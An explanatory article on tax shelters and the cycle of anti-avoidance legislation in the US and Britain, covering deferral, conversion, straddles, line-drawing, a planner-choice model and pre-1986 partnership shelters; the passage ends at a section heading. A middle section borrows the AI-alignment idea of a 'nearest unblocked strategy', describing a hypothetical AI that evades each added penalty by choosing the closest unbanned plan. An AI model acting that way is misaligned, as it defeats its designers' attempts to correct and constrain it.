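# Tax shelters and the cycle of legislation against avoidance

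## What tax shelters are and why closing one may open another

A tax shelter is an arrangement that produces tax losses or other tax benefits, which its owner uses to reduce the tax on other income. A surgeon might buy a share in a partnership that owns an office building, report a loss on the building every year, and pay less tax on her salary as a result. Many individual Americans bought shelters in the 1970s and early 1980s. Large corporations bought more elaborate ones in the 1990s, and in Britain small specialist firms were still selling schemes to well-paid individuals in the 2010s. The US Congress has passed laws against shelters since 1969, and the British Parliament has passed many of its own, but new shelters kept appearing in both countries after old ones closed.

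The economist Andrew Samwick, in *Tax Shelters and Passive Losses after the Tax Reform Act of 1986*, defines shelters by their purpose of creating paper losses to offset other income. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Background on Tax Shelters* (1983), a briefing by congressional staff, distinguishes shelters that use incentives Congress enacted on purpose, such as quick write-offs for oil drilling, from those that use devices Congress never intended and those that inflate a deduction. A shelter was usually considered "abusive" if investors had formed it mainly for the tax benefits, whatever its prospects as a business.

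### Avoidance and evasion

Tax avoidance means reducing tax through arrangements that the taxpayer claims are legal, while tax evasion means concealing or misstating facts. A shopkeeper who leaves cash sales off his return is evading tax. An employee is avoiding tax if she takes her pay as a loan from a trust, on the understanding that nobody will ask her to repay it, and reports the arrangement truthfully. The Tax Policy Center's *Tax Cheats, Dodgers, Avoiders, And Evaders* defines evasion in the legal sense as a voluntary, intentional violation of a known legal duty, and adds that there is no agreement on what the looser everyday terms mean.

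HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, has defined avoidance as using tax law to get an advantage "that Parliament never intended". Using that definition, it estimated that avoidance cost £5 billion in 2010–11 and evasion £4 billion, according to *Tax avoidance* (2012), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor. HMRC attributed another £4 billion to differences of opinion about how the law applied to complex transactions. It did not count ordinary tax planning, such as putting savings into an account that Parliament made tax-free, as a loss. HMRC's *Tax gaps* statistics of June 2025 still list avoidance, evasion and legal interpretation separately.

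An avoider's claim to comply with the law may be wrong. In 2012 HMRC believed that most of the schemes then on sale would fail in court, but proving this could take many years, and the user kept the money in the meantime. A user who lost paid the tax with interest.

### How a shelter saves tax

Income tax is charged on income after deductions, which are amounts a taxpayer may subtract. The tax saved by a deduction depends on the taxpayer's marginal rate, the rate on the last dollar of income. In 1983 the top federal rate in the United States was 50 percent, so a $2,000 deduction saved a top-rate taxpayer $1,000. The same deduction would have saved someone with a marginal rate of 20 percent only $400.

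Some deductions cost no cash in the year the taxpayer claims them. The owner of a machine or a building, for example, deducts depreciation, an annual allowance for loss of value. The owner computes it from the asset's basis, the amount that tax law counts as invested in the asset. If someone buys a machine for $100,000, that price is the starting basis. After $30,000 of depreciation the basis is $70,000, so selling the machine for $90,000 produces a taxable gain of $20,000.

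Borrowed money generally counts toward basis in the same way as the taxpayer's own. In an example from the Joint Committee on Taxation, an investor in the 50 percent bracket puts up $10,000, borrows $90,000, and reports a tax loss of $30,000 in the first year. The loss saves $15,000 of tax, more than the investor put in. If the loan is nonrecourse, meaning that the lender can claim only the financed asset, the investor can lose no more than the $10,000. A high basis is therefore valuable even when no real investment backs it. The Treasury Department's *The Problem of Corporate Tax Shelters* (1999) describes corporations that transferred property "subject to" a debt and claimed bases far above the property's value, until a law enacted in June 1999 stopped them.

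Deferral moves tax into later years. A top-rate taxpayer who deducts $2,000 this year, and receives $2,000 of income from the investment next year, saves $1,000 in tax now and pays $1,000 a year later. The total tax is the same, but the taxpayer has had the use of $1,000 for a year without paying interest. A bank lending at 15 percent would have charged $150. The gain grows with the delay. At 15 percent a year, a $1,000 tax bill due in one year has a present value of $1,000 ÷ 1.15, or about $870. If the bill is due in ten years, its present value is $1,000 ÷ 1.15¹⁰, or about $247.

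Conversion turns highly taxed income into income taxed at a lower rate. Suppose the same taxpayer deducts $1,000 of depreciation on an asset and later sells it for what she paid. The deduction saves her $500. The sale produces a gain of $1,000 because the depreciation lowered her basis. In 1983 the top rate on capital gains was 20 percent, so she pays $200. She is $300 ahead on an investment that earned nothing. Congress had tried to stop this with "recapture" rules, which tax such a gain at ordinary rates up to the amount of the earlier depreciation, but in 1983 those rules still covered only some of the income that investors converted.

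### The cycle of schemes and rules

Gaps like these exist because tax rules rely on proxies, which are measurable things used in place of what lawmakers care about. An income tax is meant to tax a person's real gain, but officials cannot easily observe that gain each year, so the law generally waits for a sale and measures it then. The Treasury Department traced much shelter activity to simplifying conventions of this kind.

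A scheme that exploits such a gap tends to go through the same stages: it spreads among clients, the tax authority learns of it, a rule blocks it, and planners look for a substitute. The authority sometimes learns of a scheme only from returns that arrive months after the end of the tax year, but a rule can follow quickly once it has the details. On 5 March 2012, HMRC received details of a scheme that used a property business to manufacture losses for wealthy individuals. On 13 March, ministers announced a change in the law that took effect that day. HMRC thought the change had worked but said it was too early to be certain.

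A targeted rule, or patch, blocks one identified scheme, while a category rule blocks a whole class of arrangements, whatever their details. Many rules fall somewhere between the two. In 1976 Congress passed an "at-risk" rule, which let investors deduct losses only up to the amount they stood to lose, and applied it to farming, oil and gas exploration, films and equipment leasing. Two years later it extended the rule to other activities but left real estate exempt.

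The National Audit Office found that a small, targeted change in the law often dealt with the scheme at hand, but also made the law longer, sometimes opened new opportunities for avoidance, and left promoters free to sell variants that got round its conditions. HMRC had therefore begun in some cases to prefer broader rules written around a principle. American officials had reached a harsher view of targeted rules by 1999, after Congress had enacted nearly 30 narrow provisions in a few years. Lawrence Summers, then Deputy Treasury Secretary, compared the work to painting the Brooklyn Bridge, where one section needs paint as soon as another is finished. He was arguing for the Treasury's own broader proposals, and his remark that taxpayers "will simply move" to other transactions was a forecast.

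The quantity to measure is displacement, the share of blocked avoidance that reappears by another route. If a rule stops schemes that cost £100 million a year in lost tax, and the same clients then avoid £60 million a year through new ones, displacement is 60 percent and the rule still brings in £40 million a year.

It is rarely possible to measure how much of the avoidance blocked by a new law moves to another shelter. In Britain, groups of investors set up partnerships that reported losses larger than the sums invested, often with the help of loans that went round in a circle, and each partner set a share of the loss against other income. Parliament legislated against these schemes in March 2007. Promoters responded with schemes that produced a deduction for interest payments instead, and by 2012 HMRC estimated that £1.1 billion of tax was at risk from the interest schemes, which had about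 900 users. No one knows how much tax those users would have avoided through partnerships under the old law, so the share of avoidance that moved cannot be calculated. The partnership schemes also continued after the change. Tax returns that reported one rose from 337 to 2,169 a year between 2005 and 2011, though stricter reporting duties may account for part of the increase.

However, most of the practitioners the auditors consulted thought that changes in the law had reduced the opportunities for avoidance, and that the large accountancy firms had become less active. By 2025 the British government was describing its target as "the small number of remaining promoters" in *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance*.

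### The nearest unblocked strategy

Writers on artificial intelligence call the planner's substitute a "nearest unblocked strategy". The entry of that name in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), describes a decision procedure that ranks some option X as best. The designers dislike X and add a penalty P to exclude it. The procedure may then rank X′ highest, where X′ is the option most like X that serves the same goal without triggering P.

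The article gives the example of an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. It plans to give people heroin, and the programmers penalise that. It turns to cocaine, and they penalise the known drugs one by one, so it starts looking for a new drug they haven't listed. When they penalise giving people any drug, it considers having an outside machine do it, and then paying humans to do it. Each patch seems to work until the AI can think of more options, and it then chooses a plan that changes just enough to escape the latest penalty.

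Closing one tax shelter may recover little revenue if a close substitute is still profitable. Suppose one scheme saves a client £100 of tax for a fee of £10, and a variant saves £95 for a fee of £15. The client buys the first scheme and is £90 better off. When a rule blocks it, the client switches to the variant, which still leaves a profit of £80. The rule has recovered only £5 of the £100, so displacement is 95 percent. If the variant had cost more than it saved, and no better scheme were available, the rule would have recovered the full £100.

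The article gives three necessary conditions for this pattern, one of which is that something must be searching for options by their consequences, so that whatever made one option attractive can make another attractive too. A promoter who designs transactions for the tax they save is searching in this way.

There must also be a wide range of options. Nobody can list every possible transaction to check that none works like a banned one, and HMRC had counted 82 variants of the partnership loss scheme alone by 2012. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a designer can list every square and be sure that none of the others works like the centre.

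Finally, the people who write the rules must lack a full specification of what they want. Tax statutes contain no exact test of whether a result is one that legislators wanted. A chess program can have an exact test for a win, so although chess is complicated, the program's designers need not forbid bad positions one by one. British judges ask what Parliament intended, but they look for the answer mostly in the words of the statute, which may not fully express that intention. In *Mayes v HMRC* (2011), Lord Justice Thomas reluctantly found for the taxpayers, although he wrote that they had received benefits "that Parliament cannot possibly have intended".

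The Arbital article argues that where people expect no legal or social penalty for obeying the letter of the law rather than its spirit, banning a profitable strategy very often leads them to a similar one that barely escapes the ban. It cites no cases, and it calls people who obey the law a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms. The condition about penalties also leaves room for exceptions, since a government can punish people for breaking the spirit of a rule, or make the search for a similar strategy less rewarding.

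### Seven remedies and three disputes

Lawyers, economists and officials have proposed or tried seven main remedies.

- Close each scheme with a targeted rule when it comes to light, which disturbs little honest business.
- Close the whole category, so that a new variant falls under the rule that stopped the old one.
- Cut the payoff, by lowering tax rates and removing special preferences, until there is less to gain from looking.
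- Judge substance: under the American economic substance doctrine, a transaction that changes little besides tax earns no tax benefit, even if it fits the words of the statute.
- Force promoters and users to disclose schemes early, while few clients have bought them.
- Pursue the promoters themselves, as Britain does with the measures in *Tackling promoters of marketed tax avoidance*, among them a ban on promoting arrangements that have no realistic prospect of success.
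- Put a floor under the total tax, as Congress did in 1982 when it required individuals to pay at least 20 percent of a broad measure of income above an exemption.

Governments can combine these remedies. In 1999 the Treasury Department called for disclosure, heavier penalties, a statutory test of economic substance and a tax on promoters' fees together. But the remedies rest on different beliefs about how planners respond, and those beliefs conflict on three points.

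Advocates of category rules and substance tests expect a broad rule to last because it leaves planners no similar shelter to switch to. Their opponents expect planners to find shelters outside the rule eventually. Some add that a broad rule does harm even when it works. Critics of the 1999 proposals, for example, warned that a vague definition of avoidance would deter legitimate transactions.

Closing a shelter may reduce avoidance or only move it into other schemes. Closing shelters one by one is easy to defend if little avoidance moves. If nearly all of it does, there is a stronger case for remedies that target the payoff, the promoter or the total tax bill, since these do not depend on guessing the next scheme.

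The last dispute is whether any of this applies to AI systems. Tax planners are people who charge fees and can lose a licence or a reputation, whereas the AI in the original argument keeps gaining new options as it grows more capable. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether such a system could work out from enough example patches what else its makers would forbid, and that question remains open.

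## Where avoidance opportunities come from

An income tax leaves room for avoidance wherever it treats similar things differently. *The General Theory of Tax Avoidance* (Stiglitz 1986) sorts the methods into three: postponing tax (deferral), shifting income between people who pay different rates, and exploiting the different treatment of different kinds of income, as when ordinary income is converted into capital gains (conversion). Income can be shifted within a family. If a shopkeeper with a marginal rate of 50 percent pays her son, whose rate is 20 percent, $100 for work in the shop, her tax falls by $50 and his rises by $20, so the family saves $30.

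Together these methods could in theory remove most of the tax on income from capital. Stiglitz's result assumes a perfect capital market, in which anyone can borrow or lend any amount at one interest rate and trading costs nothing. If that rate is 10 percent, an investor with a marginal tax rate of 50 percent could borrow $1,000 to buy an asset that also grows by 10 percent a year. After a year the asset has gained $100 and she owes $100 of interest, so she breaks even before tax. But she deducts the interest now, which saves her $50, and owes no tax on the gain until she sells. If she also receives $50,000 a year in dividends, she can borrow $500,000 in the same way and deduct enough interest to offset them, and with a larger loan she could offset her salary too.

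Governments still collect tax on capital because real markets make such plans hard to carry out. Few banks will lend someone ten times her annual dividends against an asset that might fall in value. A high interest rate is less of an obstacle because the interest is deductible. If the bank charges 15 percent, the $1,000 loan costs $150, or $75 after the deduction, and the asset still gains $100. At a 50 percent tax rate, the plan fails only when the interest rate exceeds 20 percent, as long as the gain stays untaxed. At a 28 percent tax rate, it fails at just under 14 percent.

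The investor also takes a risk, because the loan must be repaid even if the asset collapses. *Relational Tax Planning* examines rules that grant tax benefits only to people who accept some risk, and it treats risk as something taxpayers must often take on in exchange for a lower tax bill.

Tax scholars call such obstacles frictions. The economists Myron Scholes and Mark Wolfson used the word in their work on business tax planning. The law professor David Schizer applied it to narrow tax reforms in *Frictions as a constraint on tax planning* (2001). He defines frictions as constraints on planning that come from outside the tax law, such as transaction costs and financial accounting. For instance, a public company may turn down a scheme that would also lower the profit it reports to shareholders.

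### The straddle

A straddle postpones tax with two investments that cancel each other out. Suppose an investor with a marginal rate of 50 percent has made a trading profit of $100,000 this year and would owe $50,000 on it. In the autumn she takes out two contracts on silver. One gains when the price rises, and the other gains by the same amount when it falls. By December one contract is up $100,000 and the other is down $100,000, so she has made nothing on the two together.

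She closes the losing contract in December and deducts the $100,000 loss, so she owes no tax on her trading profit this year. She replaces the contract with a similar one to stay protected against further price changes, then closes the winning contract in January. That gain counts as income for the new year, so she has put off $50,000 of tax by a year. At an interest rate of 15 percent, the delay is worth $7,500, less the brokers' fees. She can set up another straddle next autumn and put the tax off again. If the law also taxes the January gain at a lower rate than the profit it replaced, the straddle converts income as well as deferring it.

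The scheme depends on the realization requirement, under which the law generally counts a gain or loss only when the owner sells or exchanges the asset. A taxpayer who holds two opposite positions can choose which one to sell first. Congress has since restricted this. Section 1092 of the US tax code bars taxpayers from claiming losses in certain cases where they have an identifiable, related gain, as the law professor David Weisbach (1999) notes in *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law*.

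But the realization requirement remains, and so does the need to decide what counts as a sale. In a "short sale against the box", an investor who owned shares that had risen in value borrowed identical shares from a broker and sold those. After that, any gain on one position matched a loss on the other, so changes in the share price no longer affected her. She had cash roughly equal to the value of her shares, yet she still legally owned them and owed no tax. In 1997 Congress enacted section 1259, which treats this as a sale. Weisbach doubted that the change would achieve much, because it drew a new line between similar transactions.

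Frictions help explain why some rules of this kind work better than others. Section 1259 uses the same statutory language as section 1260, which Congress aimed at investors who used derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset) to get the returns of a hedge fund with less tax. In theory, a taxpayer can avoid either section by accepting a modest change in her economic return. Schizer (2002), in *Frictions and tax-advantaged hedge fund returns*, found that this was common under section 1259 but much more difficult under section 1260, because securities dealers could not supply the derivative that an investor would have needed. Section 1260 still led some investors to use insurance and offshore corporations instead.

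Public deals provide some evidence on the size of these obstacles. In *Frictions and Tax-Motivated Hedging*, Gentry and Schizer (2003) identified 61 offerings of exchangeable securities between 1993 and 2001, which raised $24 billion and could be used by the issuers to hedge their holdings. They found non-tax costs that made this method expensive, and used them to explain why taxpayers often preferred private contracts with derivatives dealers. A rule aimed at public offerings would therefore not have covered the cheaper private contracts.

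### Where to draw the line

Weisbach's 1999 article treats these disputes as examples of one problem. Tax law often has two fixed points, such as selling an asset and holding it, with a continuous range of transactions between them. Lawmakers must draw a line somewhere in that range. Transactions just on either side of the line will be similar, so people will switch from the heavily taxed one to the lightly taxed one.

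The line between debt and equity shows how quickly this can happen. A company can deduct the interest it pays to lenders but not the dividends it pays to shareholders, so it wants as much of its financing as possible to count as debt. In 1969 Congress authorised the Treasury Department to define the difference, and in 1980 the department proposed regulations. Before they took effect, investment bankers had designed an instrument that qualified as debt under the new definition, although no court would have accepted it as debt under the old law. The Treasury withdrew the regulations.

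Weisbach argues that the usual ways of settling such questions do not work. Courts and officials look for the essential meaning of words like "debt" or "corporation", but those meanings are unclear in the cases that people dispute. Looking to a rule's purpose may not help either. For example, two common reasons for the realization requirement, which delays tax on a gain until the asset is sold, are that the asset may be hard to value and that its owner may lack the cash to pay. The requirement also covers publicly traded shares, though neither reason applies to them.

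He proposes to judge each line by the waste it causes. Suppose wheat and barley both cost $1 a bushel, people buy 100 bushels of each, and the government puts a 30 percent tax on wheat alone. If nobody changes their shopping, the tax raises $30. If people cut their wheat purchases to 50 bushels and buy barley with the rest of their money, it raises $15. They lose more than $15, however, because they pay the tax and also eat barley when they would have preferred wheat. Economists call the extra loss deadweight loss. It is approximately

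½ × ε × P × Q × t²

where P is the price, Q the quantity people bought before the tax, t the tax rate, and ε the elasticity, meaning the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one percent. With an elasticity of 1, the wheat tax wastes about $4.50. With an elasticity of 2 it wastes $9, and doubling the tax rate multiplies the waste by four.

Demand for a transaction is elastic when it has a close substitute, so taxing one and not the other is wasteful. In *An Efficiency Analysis of the Line Drawing in the Tax Law* (2000), Weisbach concludes that lawmakers should generally tax a transaction like its closest substitutes. The best place for a line is then where the transactions on either side are poor substitutes for each other. In *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* (2020), Fox and Goldin describe a sharp line as one where a small change in circumstances leads to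 a significant change in legal treatment. Lawmakers may be able to use a sliding scale instead, so that the tax changes gradually and a small change in a transaction saves little tax.

Weisbach's main example is the line between corporations and partnerships. The United States taxes a corporation's profit and then taxes the shareholders on their dividends, but taxes a partnership's profit only once. Until the 1990s the authorities told the two apart partly by four factors, including whether a business had centralised management and unlimited life. Businesses could adjust these factors with little effect on how they operated. In 1996 the Treasury Department replaced the four factors with "check-the-box" regulations. Roughly, these treat a business whose shares are publicly traded as a corporation and let any other business choose how it is classified.

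He illustrates the case for the change with ten invented businesses, each of which would owe $100 if it were a corporation. The public trading line covers six of them, and one rearranges its affairs to escape, so the tax raises $500. The four-factor test covers all ten, but four escape, so it raises $600. Adding the four factors to the public trading line would therefore raise another $500 if nobody reacted, but it actually raises only $100, a ratio of 5 to 1. If other taxes have a lower ratio, the government can raise that $100 from them with less waste.

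A line can also be too hard to avoid. Suppose the one business that escapes the public trading line spends $99 to do so, while the four that escape the four-factor test spend $20 each. The public trading line then wastes $99 and raises $500, while the four-factor test wastes $80 and raises $600. The four-factor test is better on both counts, even though more businesses escape it. The number of people who avoid a rule is therefore a poor way to judge it, because the cost of each escape also matters.

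Government revenue forecasts sometimes include a guess about how readily taxpayers will find another way to avoid a tax. In the 1990s companies began to issue monthly income preferred stock (MIPS), which worked like preferred shares for almost every purpose except tax, where most advisers treated it as debt. In 1996 the Treasury Department proposed taxing it as shares, but Congress rejected the proposal. Officials had estimated that this and several related proposals would raise at most $189 million over five years, although companies had issued $10.7 billion of the securities in 1995 alone. Weisbach infers that the forecasters must have expected companies to get around the new line between debt and shares about as easily as the old one.

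### A model of the planner's choice

The effect of closing one scheme depends on what else the planner could do. Suppose she compares the schemes available to her and picks the one with the highest value of

t × L − c − p

where t is the tax rate, L the loss that the scheme produces, c its cost, and p the expected penalty. The cost includes fees and any frictions, such as unwanted risk. The expected penalty is the chance that the tax authority defeats the scheme, multiplied by what the planner would then have to pay, including the tax she had avoided. If every scheme has a negative value, she does nothing.

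In the following invented example there are three schemes, each of which produces a loss of 100, and the expected penalty is zero.

| Scheme | Cost | Net gain at a 50% tax rate | Net gain at a 28% tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 18 |
| B | 14 | 36 | 14 |
| C | 30 | 20 | −2 |

At a 50 percent rate the planner chooses scheme A. If the government closes it, she moves to scheme B, which leaves her worse off by 4 in fees and inconvenience. The Treasury gains nothing, because she still avoids 50 of tax. If the government closes scheme B as well, she moves to scheme C and still gains 20. At a 28 percent rate, closing schemes A and B ends the avoidance, because scheme C costs more than it saves. Congress cut rates by about this much in 1986.

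Brennan and Schizer (2024), in *Transaction-Specific Tax Reform in Three Steps*, write that narrow rules are often "ineffective or even counterproductive". The model shows one way a narrow rule can be counterproductive. Closing scheme A at the 50 percent rate would increase the planner's spending on avoidance and raise no tax.

Each of the seven remedies changes a different part of the calculation.

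| Remedy | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Close each scheme | Reduces L to zero for one scheme |
| Close the category | Reduces L to zero for every scheme in the class |
| Cut the payoff | Lowers t; removing a tax preference lowers L |
| Judge substance | Raises p, because a court may deny the loss; can raise c, if planners add real risk to strengthen their case |
| Force disclosure | Raises p, because the authority is more likely to find the scheme |
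| Pursue promoters | Raises c, if fewer firms sell schemes or they charge more |
| Put a floor under total tax | Limits the tax that all schemes together can save |

Several of these can have the same effect as a rate cut. Suppose the rate stays at 50 percent, but there is an even chance that a court will deny the loss and make the planner repay the 50 of tax. The expected repayment is 25, so the three schemes are now worth 15, 11 and −5, and closing schemes A and B is again enough to end the avoidance. A minimum tax can have a stronger effect. If it limits her tax saving to 12, scheme A is worth only 2 and scheme B loses money, so only scheme A needs to be closed.

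The example assumes a single planner with a large loss to claim, but some clients gain barely enough from a scheme to use it. A second client who needs a loss of only 25 but faces the same fixed costs would save 12.5 in tax at a 50 percent rate. Scheme A would therefore leave her 2.5 better off, and scheme B would leave her 1.5 worse off. When the government closes scheme A, she stops avoiding tax and the larger client moves to scheme B. Together they avoided 62.5 of tax before the closure and avoid 50 after it, so displacement is 80 percent. A targeted rule may thus drive out small users while large ones continue.

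The list of schemes is also fixed in this example. In practice, closing scheme A gives promoters a reason to look for something cheaper than scheme B. A new design is worth paying for if they can sell it to enough clients before the government closes it too.

### Is avoidance always harmful?

Some people argue that not every loss to the Treasury in the model is a harm. An investor who drills for oil to get the quick write-off is responding as Congress hoped. A transaction can also serve a business purpose while saving tax. *Tax Shelters or Efficient Tax Planning?* (Borek, Frattarelli and Hart, 2014) proposes to distinguish the two with the property rights theory of the firm. The theory explains ownership in terms of who should control an asset when a contract leaves a question open. On this view, a transfer of ownership may have an economic purpose that a test focused on immediate profit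 would miss.

Avoidance may do some good if it weakens a bad tax. According to Weisbach, most scholars see no justification for taxing corporate profit twice. A company that issued MIPS escaped one of the two taxes while raising money in much the same way as before, and economists might welcome that.

Weisbach considers the effects of allowing the transaction. Treating MIPS as debt helps when they replace ordinary debt, because their holders have weaker rights and the company is less likely to suffer a costly bankruptcy. When they replace shares, holders gain stronger rights, the risk of financial distress rises, and the government loses revenue. He cites a study by Mark Gergen and Paula Schmitz whose preliminary data suggested that MIPS mostly replaced shares. Avoiding a bad tax could therefore still make things worse, though he thought the evidence incomplete.

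He gives less weight to what lawmakers intended, because their intentions are often too vague to settle difficult cases. Congress clearly meant to deny deductions for bribes, for example, but officials cannot tell from that goal which doubtful payments to include. In those cases he would weigh the goal against the cost of the behaviour that the line encourages.

His later essay, *Ten truths about tax shelters* (2002), is harsher about tax planning in general, calling it "almost always positively bad for society". *Creating Failures*, an article on how governments should treat tax planning, quotes that judgement and observes that the opposing arguments Weisbach discusses set aside a class of legitimate planning without defining it precisely. A test based on consequences requires good predictions instead of such a definition.

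Those predictions can be wrong, as Weisbach's favourite reform, the check-the-box regulations, suggests. By 1999 he reported signs that the regulations were costing the government more than expected. International companies had used the new choice to create hybrid entities, which counted as corporations under foreign law and partnerships under American law, and the Treasury Department was already trying to restrict these entities.

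## The partnership shelters sold to the public before 1986

In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business and is personally liable for its debts. The limited partners supply most of the money, take no part in management, and can lose no more than they have paid in or promised. Most of the shelters sold to individual Americans in the 1970s and early 1980s took this form, because it let a promoter sell tax losses to people who had no other involvement in the business.

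A partnership pays no income tax. Each partner reports a share of its profit or loss on a personal return. If 100 equal partners own an apartment building that loses $1 million, each of them has a $10,000 loss to deduct from a salary. If they owned the building through an ordinary corporation, only the corporation could deduct the loss.

Partners could also divide income and deductions unequally. The Joint Committee on Taxation describes a partnership with $100 of income before depreciation and $100 of depreciation, so that it has no taxable profit. Within limits, the partners could agree to give all the income to partner A and all the depreciation to partner B. B then had a $100 loss to deduct from other income. This was worth arranging if A paid tax at a low rate.

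A partner could deduct losses only up to his basis, roughly the money he had put in plus his portion of the partnership's debts. A limited partner got little basis from an ordinary loan because he did not have to repay it. But Treasury regulations divided a nonrecourse loan, for which nobody was personally liable, among all the partners. A limited partner who had put in $10,000 could therefore add part of a nonrecourse mortgage to his basis and deduct more than he could lose.

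### Who bought shelters and how brokers sold them

*What Happened to Limited Partnerships?* (Knight and Knight, 1997) reports that private partnerships asked each investor for between $20,000 and $150,000. Others usually asked for about $10,000, and a few sold interests for as little as $2,000. Brokers earned their highest commissions on partnerships, and some told cautious customers that risky ones were safe. In 1993 regulators accused Prudential Securities of widespread fraud in selling more than $7 billion of partnerships to over 400,000 investors during the 1980s, an average of about $17,500 each.

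Senator John Danforth said in 1986 that "it seemed like every dentist in Missouri owned a piece of a barge", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Senate Bill Aims Wrecking Ball at Tax Shelters*. Barges suited partnerships that leased out equipment because barge designs hardly change. A partnership that bought computers might have found nobody to rent or buy them a few years later, but barges, boxcars and shipping containers stayed in demand.

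Samwick identified 246 probable shelter investors in a sample of 1986 tax returns. The 14 percent of them who paid the top rate of 50 percent reported half of the group's partnership losses, but about 35 percent of the losses belonged to people whose marginal rates were at least five points lower. These people saved less tax from each dollar of loss, so promoters who needed their money had to offer better terms, which were a bargain for top-rate investors.

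### How a building produced a tax loss

In Samwick's example of a real estate shelter, an investor buys a $100,000 property with $25,000 down and a 25-year loan of $75,000 at 12 percent. Rents start at $8,000 a year, property taxes start at $2,000, and the building's price rises 8 percent a year. The law lets her depreciate the full $100,000 over 18 years, including the part she bought with borrowed money.

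| First year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rent | $8,000 |
| Mortgage interest | −$9,000 |
| Property taxes | −$2,000 |
| Depreciation | −$5,556 |
| Taxable result | −$8,556 |

At a 50 percent tax rate, the loss of $8,556 saves her $4,278 of tax on her other income. Her cash payments, including a nondeductible $750 loan repayment, exceed the rent by $3,750. The tax saving covers this gap and leaves her with $528.

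After five years she sells the building for $146,933. Her depreciation deductions have lowered its basis to $72,222, so she has a taxable gain of $74,711. The law excludes 60 percent of a long-term capital gain from income and taxes the rest at 50 percent, so the effective rate is 20 percent and she owes $14,942. Her internal rate of return on the $25,000 is 21.88 percent a year, which is the interest rate at which everything she receives later is worth what she paid at the start.

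Changing one of Samwick's assumptions at a time shows how much each tax benefit contributes.

| Version of the example | Annual return |
|---|---|
| As described | 21.9% |
| No loan: the investor pays the full $100,000 | 11.3% |
| No deductions for depreciation | 16.2% |
| No exclusion for capital gains | 11.9% |
| No income tax of any kind | 17.2% |

Without the loan, the building makes a taxable profit of $444 in its first year, so the investor has no loss to set against her salary. Borrowing also raises the return apart from any tax benefit, because the property earns 14 percent a year before tax and the bank charges 12. Depreciation adds nearly six percentage points to the return and the capital gains exclusion adds ten. The two effects overlap, because part of the exclusion's value comes from taxing depreciation at 20 percent after the investor has deducted it at 50.

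The last row means that the investor earns more under the income tax than she would without one. A shelter could therefore make a building worth buying even if it was a poor investment before tax. In Samwick's calculation, if the price and rent rise by 4 percent a year instead of 8, the investment earns only about 5 percent before tax, far below the mortgage rate, but still returns 12.26 percent after tax. He leaves out maintenance and fees, so an actual investor would have earned less. In 1986 a San Diego investment consultant told the Los Angeles Times that he could see 15 new office buildings from his window, "all of them half-empty".

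### Inflated prices

Samwick's investor pays a fair price for her building, but in many abusive shelters the buyer and seller agreed on a price far above the property's value, because a higher price meant more depreciation. A bank would not normally lend against such a price, so the seller provided the loan.

Samwick explains the method with an example from the legal scholar Ted Sims. A promoter makes a teakettle for $750 and sells it for $3,000. The buyer pays $1,000 in cash and signs a note for the other $2,000, due several years later. He then depreciates the teakettle as a $3,000 asset. At a 50 percent tax rate, the extra $2,000 of depreciation saves him $1,000 in tax, as much as he paid in cash.

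When the note falls due, the buyer does not pay, and the promoter does not press him because collecting such debts would soon drive customers away. The law treats the cancelled debt as income, so the buyer now owes $1,000 of tax on it. He has only postponed his tax, but the parties can write any figure into the note, so they can postpone as much as they want.

A seller would normally refuse to report a false profit of $2,250 on a teakettle, but the instalment sale rules taxed a seller's gain only as the buyer paid. The promoter had received a third of the price, so he reported a third of the gain, or $750. At a tax rate of 30 percent, he owed $225, which left him $25 of his true profit of $250.

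The same trick was worth more with equipment, which also earned an investment tax credit, a direct reduction in tax of up to 10 percent of the purchase price. In another of Samwick's examples, investors put $10,000 into equipment for leasing and earn 8.22 percent a year. Adding a sham $30,000 note from the seller raises the credit, which the investors never have to repay, from $1,000 to $4,000, and raises the return to 43.08 percent.

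Other promoters inflated interest instead of price. The Joint Committee on Taxation describes a partnership that bought a $30,000 property with a $20,000 mortgage. The loan carried $620,155 of interest over 30 years. The promoters allocated the interest using a formula called the Rule of 78s, which assigns 30/465 of the total to the first year, 29/465 to the second, and so on. The partners could claim about $40,000 of interest in the first year, twice the amount of the loan. In June 1983 the IRS ruled that borrowers could deduct interest only as it built up on the unpaid balance, though the committee's staff expected taxpayers to challenge the ruling.

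### The rules Congress tried first

The at-risk rule of 1976 limits a taxpayer's deductible losses to the cash and property he has contributed plus any loans he must personally repay. Congress extended it in 1978 to every activity except real estate. Under the extended rule, an investor might put up $10,000, borrow $90,000 on a nonrecourse loan, and report a first-year loss of $30,000. If the money went into a film partnership, he could deduct only $10,000, which reduced his tax saving from $15,000 to $5,000 at a 50 percent tax rate. If it went into an office building, he could still deduct all $30,000.

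The at-risk rule also had a gap outside real estate, because it used personal liability as a proxy for real risk. A promoter could make the buyer personally liable for the teakettle note and still never collect it. The Joint Committee on Taxation noted that the rule often failed when an investor signed a personal note for property and then leased the property to a reliable tenant for many years. Although the investor was liable for the debt, the rent would pay it.

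Sims concluded that Congress should instead have targeted loans from the seller, whether or not the buyer was personally liable. He argued that a rule giving no tax basis for these loans would have stopped the abuse without affecting ordinary bank loans. The at-risk rule did exclude loans from other participants in the activity, but promoters could try to get around this by keeping the seller separate from the partnership.

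Congress then turned to penalties. From 1982, a taxpayer who overstated the value of property owed an extra 10 to 30 percent of the tax he had underpaid, depending on the size of the overstatement. A second law, also effective in 1982, penalised promoters who made false statements about tax benefits or claimed an asset was worth more than twice its true value. If the teakettle was really worth $1,000, its $3,000 price would have triggered both penalties, and the buyer would have owed the top rate of 30 percent. But the promoter's penalty was only 10 percent of the income from the scheme, or $1,000 if that was more.

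The 1982 law also let the government ask a court to stop a promoter from selling. By June 1983 the government had won two injunctions against sellers of illegal trust schemes and had filed two more suits, one over shelters that leased master plates for stamps. In 1984 Congress required promoters to register certain shelters with the IRS. According to Tax Notes, a tax publication, the new provisions also required organisers and sellers of potentially abusive shelters to keep lists that the IRS could use to find the investors.

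Knight and Knight report a view that laws passed before 1986 made abusive shelters worse by pushing promoters into ever more exotic deals. They give no figures to support it, and sales were also growing for other reasons.

### The 1981 tax act

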